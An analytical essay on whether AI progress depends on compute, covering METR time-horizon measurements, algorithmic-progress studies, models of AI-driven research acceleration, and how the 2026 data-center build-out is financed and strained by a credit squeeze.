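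A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. To get from two-hour tasks to 167-hour tasks, the time horizon must double about 6.4 times. That takes 45 months at seven months per doubling and 89 months at 14, a delay of 44 months. If the slowdown begins only after the first three doublings, the total is 68 months and the delay is about two years. The forecast delay is longer for 80 percent reliability because AI would have more doublings left when the slowdown began.

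The measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and times them, then has AI agents attempt the same tasks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A curve fitted to the results gives an agent's chance of success at each task length. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, that chance was 50 percent on tasks that take people about 2 hours and 17 minutes, a length called its 50 percent time horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

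In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned the same day that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The best time horizon was therefore probably at least 16 hours. Going from GPT-5's level to 16 hours took about 2.8 doublings in nine months, or a little over three months per doubling. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*, gives a doubling time of four months.

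| Months per doubling | From 2 hours to 167 hours | From 16 hours to 167 hours | Arrival, counting from 16 hours in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26 months | 14 months | Summer 2027 |
| 7 | 45 months | 24 months | Spring 2028 |
| 14 | 89 months | 47 months | Spring 2030 |

Even at half the historical rate, AI would now reach one-month tasks about three years before the forecast date of 2033. The forecast would come true only if each doubling of task length took about two years. AI progressed faster than the forecast predicted in its first year, but the slowdown it describes is not expected until around 2028, based on OpenAI's projections.

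Time horizons have become harder to interpret as they have grown. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next update in November, with much longer tasks and more that require judgment. According to Newsroom America, the exponential growth continued on tasks that a computer can check. But when METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of them useful.

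The time horizon may also be far shorter in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the lengths of tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's data. At 80 percent success, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold difference is five doublings, or 20 months of progress at the recent rate. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal time horizon also grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one. The recent speedup is therefore much better established for well-defined software tasks than for research as a whole.

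### Methods that pay off only at large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that many of the largest gains from better methods appear only when developers use a lot of compute. Developers with few chips may therefore benefit less from these methods.

Gundlach and colleagues began with a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that better methods had reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of this gain, they replaced the newer parts of a small modern language model with older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed to predict text equally well. Most of the newer parts saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain, which is less than the 21.7-fold gain found by multiplying the separate gains because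 the improvements partly overlap. Including published estimates for methods they did not test brought the total to about 76-fold, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

They then tested whether the gains increase with scale. Before 2017 the standard language model was the LSTM, which reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. Its successor, the transformer, can compare all the tokens directly. The researchers trained both kinds at a range of sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a low level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. If this trend holds at the amounts of compute developers used in 2023, the change from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain.

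A change in how developers divide training compute also matters more at large scale. A rule from 2020 was to put most additional compute into making the model bigger. In 2022, researchers at Google DeepMind found that the amount of training text should grow as fast as the model. The two rules give similar results for small models but diverge for large ones, and by 2023 the newer rule gave a 3.7-fold gain.

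In the 2026 revision of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues account for a total gain of 3,360-fold, or 11.7 doublings. About 10.4 of those come from the two changes that depend on scale.

A shortage of compute could therefore slow progress in two ways besides reducing the size of training runs. Developers would gain less from existing methods, and they might overlook new ones, because a method that excels at large scale can look ordinary in a small experiment. In 2017, a laboratory with only small computers would have seen much less reason to abandon the LSTM for the transformer.

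The study's main weakness is how far it extrapolates. Its largest model had 29 million parameters, about one eight-thousandth the size of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. Small errors in the slopes grow large over that distance, and other researchers have spent far more effort tuning large transformers than large LSTMs. The study also stops at 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning is worth as much as a tenfold increase in the compute used for pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

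Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely, partly because they measure different things. The highest comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks over time the least computing power used to train a model to a level of ability that AI had already reached.

| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute needed | What it covers |
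|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | Pretraining at the largest scales, 2012 to 2023 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | about 3-fold | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | about 3.5-fold | All methods |
| Ho, 2026 | 10-fold | All methods |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | Catching up to a known level of ability |

MIRI's range is the least relevant to a worldwide shortage, because the leaders have nobody to catch up with.

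Suppose training compute, which has recently grown about 4.5-fold a year, stopped growing. If methods still improved threefold a year, effective compute would grow at about 42 percent of its old rate. With tenfold improvement, the figure would be about 60 percent. But in the model of Whitfill and colleagues, methods would not keep improving at these rates without more experimental compute. In the simplest version, with λ and β both equal to 1, A would grow linearly instead of tripling each year. Starting from 1, it would rise by about 1.1 a year and reach 4.3 after three years, instead of 27. To avoid that slowdown, developers would need another growing source of research effort.

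### AI research done by AI

AI systems could be that source. Whitfill and colleagues assume they are not, and say that their forecast holds only until AI can drive research without more compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models the possibility. In the model, people, AI agents and experimental compute together produce research. Research improves the methods that produce more capable AI, which then does more research.

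They ask when this loop would keep accelerating without more staff or compute, and measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Three quantities matter:

- how much better methods become when research effort rises. Both have roughly tripled each year, so twice the effort eventually gives methods that are about twice as efficient.
- how much more capable AI becomes when methods improve. Methods that are twice as efficient add about 4.5 points to the index.
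- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable. This is the least certain of the three.

If each point on the index raises research effort by 15 percent, 4.5 points roughly double it. That is enough to double the efficiency of the methods again, so the loop sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. At that rate, 4.5 points raise research effort by only about half, and each round of improvement is smaller than the last. AI still speeds up research, but not enough to keep progress accelerating if compute and staff stopped growing.

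The 9 percent is a rough calculation from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in productivity, while Anthropic reported a roughly fourfold gain for its own staff. Both figures came out in 2026. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

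AI agents that do research also run on the same kinds of processors as experiments, so in a shortage a developer would have to divide its chips between agents that propose ideas and experiments that test them. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Better methods would ease this limit by letting the same chips run more agents, but only if a developer could learn enough from smaller or fewer experiments. Cunningham and colleagues note that a study of whether extra researchers can make up for less experimental compute was inconclusive.

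Progress can also slow because AI helps with only part of the work. Suppose a training run has two steps that take 50 days each. If AI makes one of them ten times faster, the run takes 55 days instead of 100. Making that step ten times faster again only shortens the run to 50.5 days. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth to come in spurts like this, because AI is likely to improve the parts of AI development that are easy to check before the harder ones. METR's failure to get useful test designs from its models is consistent with this.

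The best evidence that AI is already speeding up progress is METR's October 2026 study of research at Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speedup. Partly for that reason, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved up their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), and they now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027.

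Outsiders can't check much of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic was also buying more compute during the speedup, so the speedup does not show that AI can make up for missing compute.

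A one-time change in training might explain the speedup instead. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that continued into late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to help much. OpenAI introduced reasoning models that year and trained them with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Anthropic's speedup was about the same size and came a year later, so nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have made the same change later.

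Reinforcement learning could speed up progress for a while even if total compute grew steadily. If a developer quadruples its training compute in a year and raises the share used for reinforcement learning from 1 percent to 50 percent, compute for reinforcement learning grows 200-fold. The developer can't repeat this, because the share can only double once more. If this explanation is right, the rate of progress will again depend more on total compute once the share stops rising.

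### The pretraining data

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI published in November 2026, reports the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and it excludes reinforcement learning. All the models were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, by METR's Cotra and Denain (2026), calculates that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast, since February 2026. If the loss is a natural logarithm, as is usual, then perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token, fell by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 14 percent a year in the second.

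Faster research by AI could produce such a break, but OpenAI may also have been catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problems in early 2026 and could apply two years of accumulated research at once, on chips it already had. This account fits earlier data. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. If gw is right, much of the acceleration came from human research and compute that OpenAI had not been able to use well before, and the acceleration will end when OpenAI has caught up.

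The size of the break is also uncertain, because OpenAI's sample of code was small and the company changed how its models split text into tokens during the period, which may have affected the comparison.

Loss is an incomplete measure of a model's ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's loss curve, also says that loss doesn't fully measure ability.

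The sudden break in OpenAI's loss does not appear in broader measures of capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this may be because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Until someone confirms it, a sevenfold speedup in loss should not be read as a sevenfold speedup in AI progress.

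### What a six-week delay would cost

Anthropic announced at the end of November 2026 that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks for safety reasons. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI development to estimate the effect of a six-week delay. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that such a delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

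Anthropic's researchers keep using its chips during the delay. If final training runs take as small a share of its research compute as they did of OpenAI's, most of its research can continue. The company can then apply what it has learned to the final run. A chip shortage, by contrast, would reduce the compute available for experiments as well as for the final run.

Lifland estimates much larger effects from waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to improve later ones. If a 14-day wait applied to every improvement, AI that fully automates AI research would arrive about two weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. These estimates come from a model in which AI does a growing share of the research, so they illustrate that view but are not independent evidence for it.

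### Chip sales and one laboratory's compute

At first glance, the years since 2023 are a good test of the rule that progress follows compute. The growth rate of newly sold computing power halved after 2023, from about 2.6 doublings a year to 1.3. If the time horizon had followed chip sales, it would have doubled every 14 months instead of every seven.

Instead, progress sped up. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of the four capability measures it examined, apparently because of reasoning models and the changes that came with them. The exception was a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers had not focused on those conditions in reinforcement learning.

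However, worldwide chip sales are a poor measure of one laboratory's compute, so this result is weak evidence for or against the rule. Sales add to an existing stock of chips. If the world has 100 units of compute and annual sales rise from 20 to 120 and then to 300, growth in sales falls from sixfold to 2.5-fold. The stock rises from 100 to 220 and then to 520, so its growth increases from 2.2-fold to 2.4-fold.

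A laboratory can also take a larger share of that stock, as OpenAI did, or move chips from serving customers to research. Buyers need time to install chips and train models on them, so this year's sales mostly affect later models.

OpenAI's own compute is a better test. It grew steadily in 2024 and 2025, so under the rule of Whitfill and colleagues the time horizon should have grown steadily too. But growth in total compute does not explain why progress at OpenAI sped up in 2024, or why the best time horizons METR has measured, across all companies, have grown about twice as fast since GPT-5 as they did from 2019 to 2025.

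The speedup is good evidence against a fixed ratio between the growth of compute and the growth of the time horizon. It is much weaker evidence that progress could continue without more compute, because the leading laboratories were still adding compute very quickly. A reasonable reading is that compute sets much of the underlying pace, while changes in training and help from AI can push progress well above it for at least a year or two.

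### Evidence that would decide between the views

The most informative case would be a leading laboratory whose compute grew slowly for a year or more while it kept its staff and funding. Suppose its models' time horizon had been doubling every four months and its compute growth rate halved. After 16 months, the time horizon would be four times as long if progress slowed as much as compute growth, and 16 times as long if AI fully made up for the missing chips. Even imprecise tests could detect that difference. The share of compute the laboratory used for reinforcement learning would have to stay about the same, or a change in training could hide the effect.

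If a leading laboratory's total compute keeps growing at its present rate, the next year or two should also help distinguish between the explanations for the recent speedup. If the speedup was a one-time gain from reinforcement learning or a backlog of research, it would fade and progress would return to roughly its earlier rate. If AI is doing more of the useful research with each generation, progress should speed up again. A further speedup would not show what happens without new chips, but it would make it more likely that AI could compensate for a moderate shortage.

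Laboratories could check now whether new methods depend on scale by retraining models with old and new methods at several sizes, including much larger ones than Gundlach and colleagues could afford. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers helped little without more compute, AI researchers would probably be a poor substitute for chips.

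They also ask companies to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI agents. They found no data for the agents, so outsiders cannot yet tell how much recent progress depended on the chips that run the agents.

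## How the AI build-out is paid for and how the money could stop

The leading laboratories have added compute quickly because other companies keep building data centers for them to use. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, roughly two-thirds of it for computing equipment and the rest for buildings and power supply. He projects $10.3 trillion of US investment between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6 percent of the country's economic output each year. Canals, railroads, electrification, highways and telecommunications each took a smaller share during their booms.

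Some of this money would keep coming through almost any market panic, and some could dry up within weeks.

### Cash from operations

The most secure money is what large technology companies earn from their existing businesses, such as advertising, online shopping and software, because no lender has to approve its use. In 2026 these earnings stopped being enough to pay for the build-out. Five companies planned combined capital spending of up to $828 billion for the year, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Four of the five had negative free cash flow in the third quarter because their capital spending exceeded the cash from their operations.

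| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | Negative |
| Alphabet (Google) | up to $205 billion | Negative |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion | Positive |
| Meta | up to $145 billion | Negative |
| SpaceX | up to $88 billion | Negative |

A company can have negative free cash flow and still be very profitable. If it takes in $100 from operations and spends $110 on data centers, its free cash flow is minus $10. But its accountants spread the $110 over the years it will use the data centers, so it may report a large profit. It can also end the shortfall at any time by building less.

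Van Nieuwerburgh, who counts Oracle instead of SpaceX among the five, finds that their capital spending rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. He expects it to pass $800 billion in 2026 and to exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. A Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis paper, summarized in EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026), found only that investment nearly matched operating cash flow, but its data end in early 2026.

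If Van Nieuwerburgh's five companies have $750 billion of operating cash a year and could no longer borrow or sell new shares, they could keep building at more than 90 percent of the 2026 rate by paying no dividends. But they could not fund the expansion that investors expect, which Ma (2026), in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance*, puts at $1 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. The 90 percent estimate is slightly generous, because part of the companies' operating cash comes from AI laboratories that rent their computers, and some of those laboratories pay with investors' money.

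### Bonds and new shares

Companies can spend more than they earn by selling bonds, which they have to repay with interest, or new shares, which they never repay but which give the buyers part of the company. According to Ma, in the last week of October 2026 SpaceX closed $40 billion of debt financing, Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, and Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion by selling shares.

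The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, examined this borrowing for the first time in its *Financial Stability Report* of November 13. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Fed counted more than $680 billion of new debt for advanced computing by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Advanced computing accounted for about 31 percent of new debt among non-financial companies with good credit ratings, up from less than 6 percent in 2023.

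John Williams, president of the New York Fed, was fairly relaxed about the debt in August, telling Reuters that companies with high earnings were managing it, according to The Star's *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026). High earnings are a good reason to expect Microsoft to repay its bonds, but investors could still stop buying new ones. A pension fund that wants to spread its risks will at some point hold as much AI debt as it wants, however safe each bond is.

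### Private investment in AI laboratories

Investors in a private AI laboratory don't have to join its next funding round, so their money is less dependable than a large company's cash. A laboratory's need for this money can change quickly. Investors covered a gap of about $5 billion at Anthropic in 2025, according to Epoch AI's estimates. Anthropic prepared to go public in 2026, and its filing showed that its cash flow had turned positive in the first half of the year, according to Ma. Mills (2026) reports in *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* that Anthropic's free cash flow was also positive in the third quarter.

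A laboratory whose customers cover most or all of its spending could survive a year without new investment, though it would probably have to grow more slowly. A laboratory that still spends much more than its customers pay would have to cut research within months of running out of cash.

### Loans to neoclouds and data-center projects

Neoclouds have no older business to pay for their chips, so they borrow against the rent they expect from customers. CoreWeave, one of the largest, owed $35.6 billion at the end of June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). Its second-quarter revenue was $2.575 billion, more than double that of a year earlier, but its interest expense was $640 million, a quarter of revenue. CoreWeave lost $626 million in the quarter and would have roughly broken even without the interest.

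The interest rates on CoreWeave's loans depend on what backs them. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that CoreWeave pays about 7 percent a year on 96 percent of its debt, because most of its signed customers have top credit ratings. By the autumn, buyers of its ordinary bonds, which pay for future data centers, wanted 15 or 16 percent. If CoreWeave had to replace all of its debt at 15 percent, interest would take about half of its second-quarter revenue. It does not have to replace it all at once, but it needs new loans to keep growing.

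Schmedders (2026), in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, points out two further weaknesses. Microsoft supplied about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, and one of CoreWeave's loans runs about 24 months longer than the average customer contract behind it. During those last two years, CoreWeave would need new customers for older chips. Nvidia's promise to buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell lasts until 2032 and protects the lenders as long as Nvidia is doing well.

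The research firm Gartner predicts that more than 80 percent of neoclouds will stop operating as independent companies by 2030, according to Mills. Stronger companies could buy their chips or take over the whole business, so the chips would not disappear.

### Leases and guarantees

A large company can also get a data center without borrowing for it, as Meta is doing with Hyperion, a campus under construction in Louisiana. Meta owns 20 percent of the venture, and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own the rest. A financing vehicle called Beignet borrowed about $27 billion for the project, roughly 90 percent of its value. Meta will rent the campus under leases that can run until 2049, and its rent will help repay the debt.

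Meta can leave every four years, when the leases come up for renewal. If it did, the venture would sell the assets, and Meta would have to pay the difference if they sold for less than an agreed minimum. That minimum starts at about $28 billion and declines over time. If it were still $28 billion and the campus sold for $15 billion, Meta would pay $13 billion. EconoTimes found in Meta's accounts that the company could lose at most $46 billion on the venture, although Meta's balance sheet does not show the $27 billion as its own debt.

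Such projects have little room for error. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that Hyperion will have $1.12 available for every $1 it must pay its lenders. If a developer planned a new campus with the same margin and interest-only debt at 5 percent, a rise in the interest rate to 5.6 percent would eliminate the margin. The developer would then have to put in more of its own money, get Meta or another tenant to pay a higher rent, or abandon the project.

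The Fed found that Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet begun. They had also made more than $2 trillion of other commitments, through guarantees like Meta's and take-or-pay contracts, which require a buyer to pay whether or not it uses the goods. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, described the $3 trillion as a "potential maximum nominal value". It counts future payments in full, so a lease at $1 billion a year for 15 years counts as $15 billion, although at 6 percent interest it would be worth less than $10 billion today.

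*How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) rebuilt the total from the companies' filings and found that most of it was for their own leases and orders. Guarantees for other companies made up only about 4 percent, but that is still roughly $120 billion. A single Nvidia guarantee for a campus in Ohio could reach $105 billion if the tenant failed to pay.

Most of the $3 trillion is therefore better described as future bills than as hidden bad debt. Signed leases oblige Meta or Microsoft to pay even if investors lose interest in AI. New projects are more fragile because each needs a tenant willing to sign and lenders willing to trust that tenant. Lichtenberg reports that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier parts of this debt, and that the largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data centers and related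 borrowers. Barr warned that a sell-off could be worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides".

### How a funding stop would spread

A loss of funding would probably begin with the weakest borrowers and could then reach stronger ones:

1. Lenders demand more interest. Suppose a neocloud wants to borrow $1 billion for a data center that would earn $110 million a year before interest. At 7 percent the neocloud keeps $40 million a year. At 15 percent it loses $40 million.
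2. The neocloud cancels the project. If two-thirds of the cost was for computing equipment, suppliers lose about $670 million of orders.
3. The suppliers' profits fall by a larger percentage than their sales, because a chip factory costs almost as much to own when it is half empty.
4. Investors had paid for growth, so the suppliers' shares drop. Nvidia and other suppliers that have invested in neoclouds or guaranteed their debts can then offer less help.
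5. Lenders take the lower share prices and cancelled orders as a warning. They charge more again, this time to borrowers that had looked safe.

How far the cancellations spread depends on how many more each round causes. If $10 billion of cancelled projects leads to another $5 billion, and that to $2.5 billion, the total approaches $20 billion. If each round is as large as the last, cancellations continue until only companies that need no outside money are still building.

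A large customer could set this off without missing a payment. Schmedders argues that if a few technology giants reduced their plans, investors could mark down shares, bonds and private loans that had seemed unrelated. For example, when the rating agency S&P changed its outlook for Meta to negative, it did the same for Beignet and for the vehicle that had borrowed $12.5 billion for a Meta campus in Texas. An investor who had bought bonds from both Beignet and the Texas vehicle to spread the risk was exposed to Meta through both.

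### Where the sequence can break off

Cancelled projects reduce chip orders only if nobody else wants the chips. In late 2026 buyers were still waiting for them, so if a neocloud gave up its place in line, a hyperscaler could take it. Suppliers would lose few, if any, sales, and the losses would be limited to the neocloud's owners and lenders. Suppliers would no longer have this protection once the shortage ended.

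Chipmakers also depend less on lenders than their customers do. The St. Louis Fed paper found that they were funding their expansion from their own earnings. A fall in profits would make them more cautious about new factories, but lenders could not force them to abandon a half-finished one.

Existing loan agreements delay the effect of higher interest rates on borrowers. At the end of June, CoreWeave could still draw $10 billion under such agreements, and a higher yield on its bonds does not raise the interest it has already agreed to pay. But the delay will not help much if CoreWeave has to refinance while rates are still high.

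The slowdown might also lower interest rates. Ma cites the research firm Oxford Economics, which expects a slower build-out to ease inflation by reducing demand for chips and other equipment, and to take some pressure off long-term rates. Cheaper borrowing would then revive some of the cancelled projects, although this would take much longer than a panic in the bond market.

None of this would help much if the hyperscalers themselves cut back, because they are the most likely buyers of chips from cancelled orders and the main tenants and guarantors of projects that others finance.

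### The squeeze of autumn 2026

In June 2026 lenders were eager to fund AI data centers. The developer Applied Digital sold $1.59 billion of high-risk bonds for a CoreWeave site in North Dakota at 7 percent, down from 10 percent for the same project six months earlier (Stan, 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*). By late September, worries about Oracle's debt had drawn attention back to AI borrowing (Peck, 2026, *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight*).

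| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related debt issued worldwide in a month | $113 billion (June) | $23 billion (September) |
| Yield on CoreWeave's bonds | 9.675 percent (June) | about 15 percent (mid-October) |
| Yield on the highest-rated data-center bonds | below 5 percent (start of the year) | near 7 percent (November) |
| Financial professionals who named AI as a risk in the Fed's survey | 50 percent (May) | 87 percent (September and October) |

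Mills takes the monthly debt figures from the *Financial Times*. The 80 percent fall is measured from an unusually busy month. The Fed counted $680 billion by October, or about $68 billion a month. September was about two-thirds below that average, which is still a sharp drop, though the two counts probably cover somewhat different debts.

A bond's yield is the yearly return for someone who buys it at the current price, so the yield rises when the price falls. If CoreWeave's bonds had five years left, an increase in yield from 9.675 to 15 percent would cut the price of a bond first sold for $1,000 to about $820. Insurance against a CoreWeave default also became expensive. In mid-October, covering $1 million of its debt for a year cost almost $110,000, according to EconoTimes.

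Even safe borrowers had to pay more to borrow. *The AI boom is running out of credit* (Blakeley, 2026) reports that bank analysts warned companies would find it much harder to sell top-rated data-center bonds once yields approached 8 percent. In November, yields were about one percentage point away.

Part of the cause lay outside AI. War in Iran and high oil prices had pushed bond yields in general to their highest level in more than 20 years, and the Fed was raising interest rates again (Ma, 2026, *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?*). Dan Greenhaus, a strategist whom Ma quotes, called CoreWeave's unsecured debt one of the riskiest parts of the build-out and expected borrowers like CoreWeave to suffer first as rates rose. He did not know how much higher rates could go before the financing broke down.

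Banks and funds became choosier too. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, confirmed that his bank was tightening credit. About $18 billion of bank loans for an Oracle campus fell to distressed prices. Firmus, an AI cloud company that Nvidia backs, shelved plans to go public at a valuation above $30 billion. The bond manager Pimco had bought about $18 billion of debt for a Meta data center and $10 billion for an Oracle one. By late October it had sold roughly half of each at a profit.

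After CoreWeave's shares fell 15.5 percent, Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, said that CoreWeave needed no rescue and that its cost of capital was decreasing. That is hard to reconcile with a 15 percent yield, unless he meant loans backed by contracts with highly rated customers. Huang was not a neutral judge, because Nvidia owns CoreWeave shares and sells it chips. He resigned from Nvidia four weeks later.

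Alphabet's shares fell about 12 percent on October 29, their worst day on record, after the company reported that its free cash flow had become more negative. The next day the Nasdaq index fell 2.9 percent and the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of a poor forecast from Intel. Schmedders writes that by mid-November, suppliers to the AI boom had lost $4.2 trillion in market value since June. Their shares rallied in late November.

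But the strongest companies could still raise money. SpaceX and Microsoft together took on $65 billion of debt in the week of the sell-off, almost three times what all AI borrowers took on in September. SpaceX also builds rockets and satellites, so not all of its $40 billion was for AI. Meta's decision to sell shares suggests it did not want to rely on borrowing alone.

The squeeze had little visible effect on the largest companies' spending plans. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta went ahead with theirs, and Microsoft said its capital spending would accelerate. Chip suppliers such as TSMC and SK Hynix reported strong results. Lenders had raised their rates for weaker companies, and at least one of these had put off raising money, but chip orders had not fallen as they would if more and more companies were losing funding.

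This is good evidence that the hyperscalers can withstand a few bad months in the bond market. It is weaker evidence that they could withstand a longer credit squeeze, because they had ordered most of their 2026 chips and buildings well before September. If tighter credit changed their plans, the change would appear in their budgets for 2027 and 2028.

### Compared with the funders of earlier booms

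AI funding is again highly concentrated, as it was in a few US agencies before the cuts of the 1970s. The five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's total plan to spend up to $828 billion, while Epoch AI put global capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. Some of the $828 billion pays for warehouses, rockets and other things unrelated to AI, but if the five companies withdrew, well over half of global AI capital spending would probably stop.

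The five hyperscalers are less likely to withdraw than a government agency was. An agency could close a program and lose nothing itself, whereas a hyperscaler that stopped building would still owe rent on its leases and might lose customers to rivals that kept going. Each of the five also decides for itself, and if one withdrew, chips could become cheaper for the other four.

But all five face the same interest rates and have many of the same shareholders, so they could cut back at the same time without planning to. Debt adds another danger, because losses on billions in loans could make other lenders nervous. When DARPA ended a contract, the laboratory lost its income but did not leave that kind of debt behind.

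The Fed instead compares the build-out with the internet boom of the late 1990s. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Fed's report, says that AI investment may soon grow faster than telecommunications investment did then, but that the hyperscalers' strong cash flow had limited their need for debt, at least until 2026. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, noted in August that the build-out was less than half the size of the housing boom, which peaked at 6.6 percent of US output. Van Nieuwerburgh's projection of 3.6 percent of output a year would bring it to more than half.

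### Whether a mild slowdown would prolong the boom

In a note that Ma quotes, the veteran market analyst Ed Yardeni calls limits on finance, electricity and political support "healthy for the durability of the AI boom". He argues that when capital is harder to get, companies use it more carefully and are less likely to build too much. He expects the hyperscalers to keep their access to funding and continue spending, while neoclouds may have to pull back.

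Suppose customers will eventually pay for 100 new data centers. If lenders finance 150, a third of them will struggle and many loans will go bad at about the same time. If lenders get worried and stop at 110, far fewer loans will go bad, and the surviving borrowers will find it easier to borrow again. Gartner forecasts that AI revenue will fall well short of what the planned investment requires, which strengthens this argument.

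Tight credit is an imperfect check on overbuilding because it stops the companies with the least cash, which are not always the ones with the fewest customers. When lenders turned against CoreWeave, its revenue had more than doubled in a year. A hyperscaler can keep building unneeded data centers for much longer because it can pay for them itself. No one can tell at the start whether a slowdown will stay mild, and Yardeni himself warned that share prices could fall further if any of the limits tightened.

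AI research could also slow during a longer boom. The five companies' capital spending roughly doubled in 2026, but Ma reports projections that it will rise by only about a quarter in 2027, to $1 trillion. Even if no lender panics, the growth of compute after 2026 will depend more on how much computing power each dollar buys.

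## What contracts reveal about demand

Nobody knows what AI will earn in 2030, so companies that need investors for chips and data centers point to their contracts. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), managers cited a combined contract backlog of more than $2 trillion at the cloud companies as evidence of demand. (Contract backlog is revenue that customers have promised under signed contracts but that the seller has not yet earned.)

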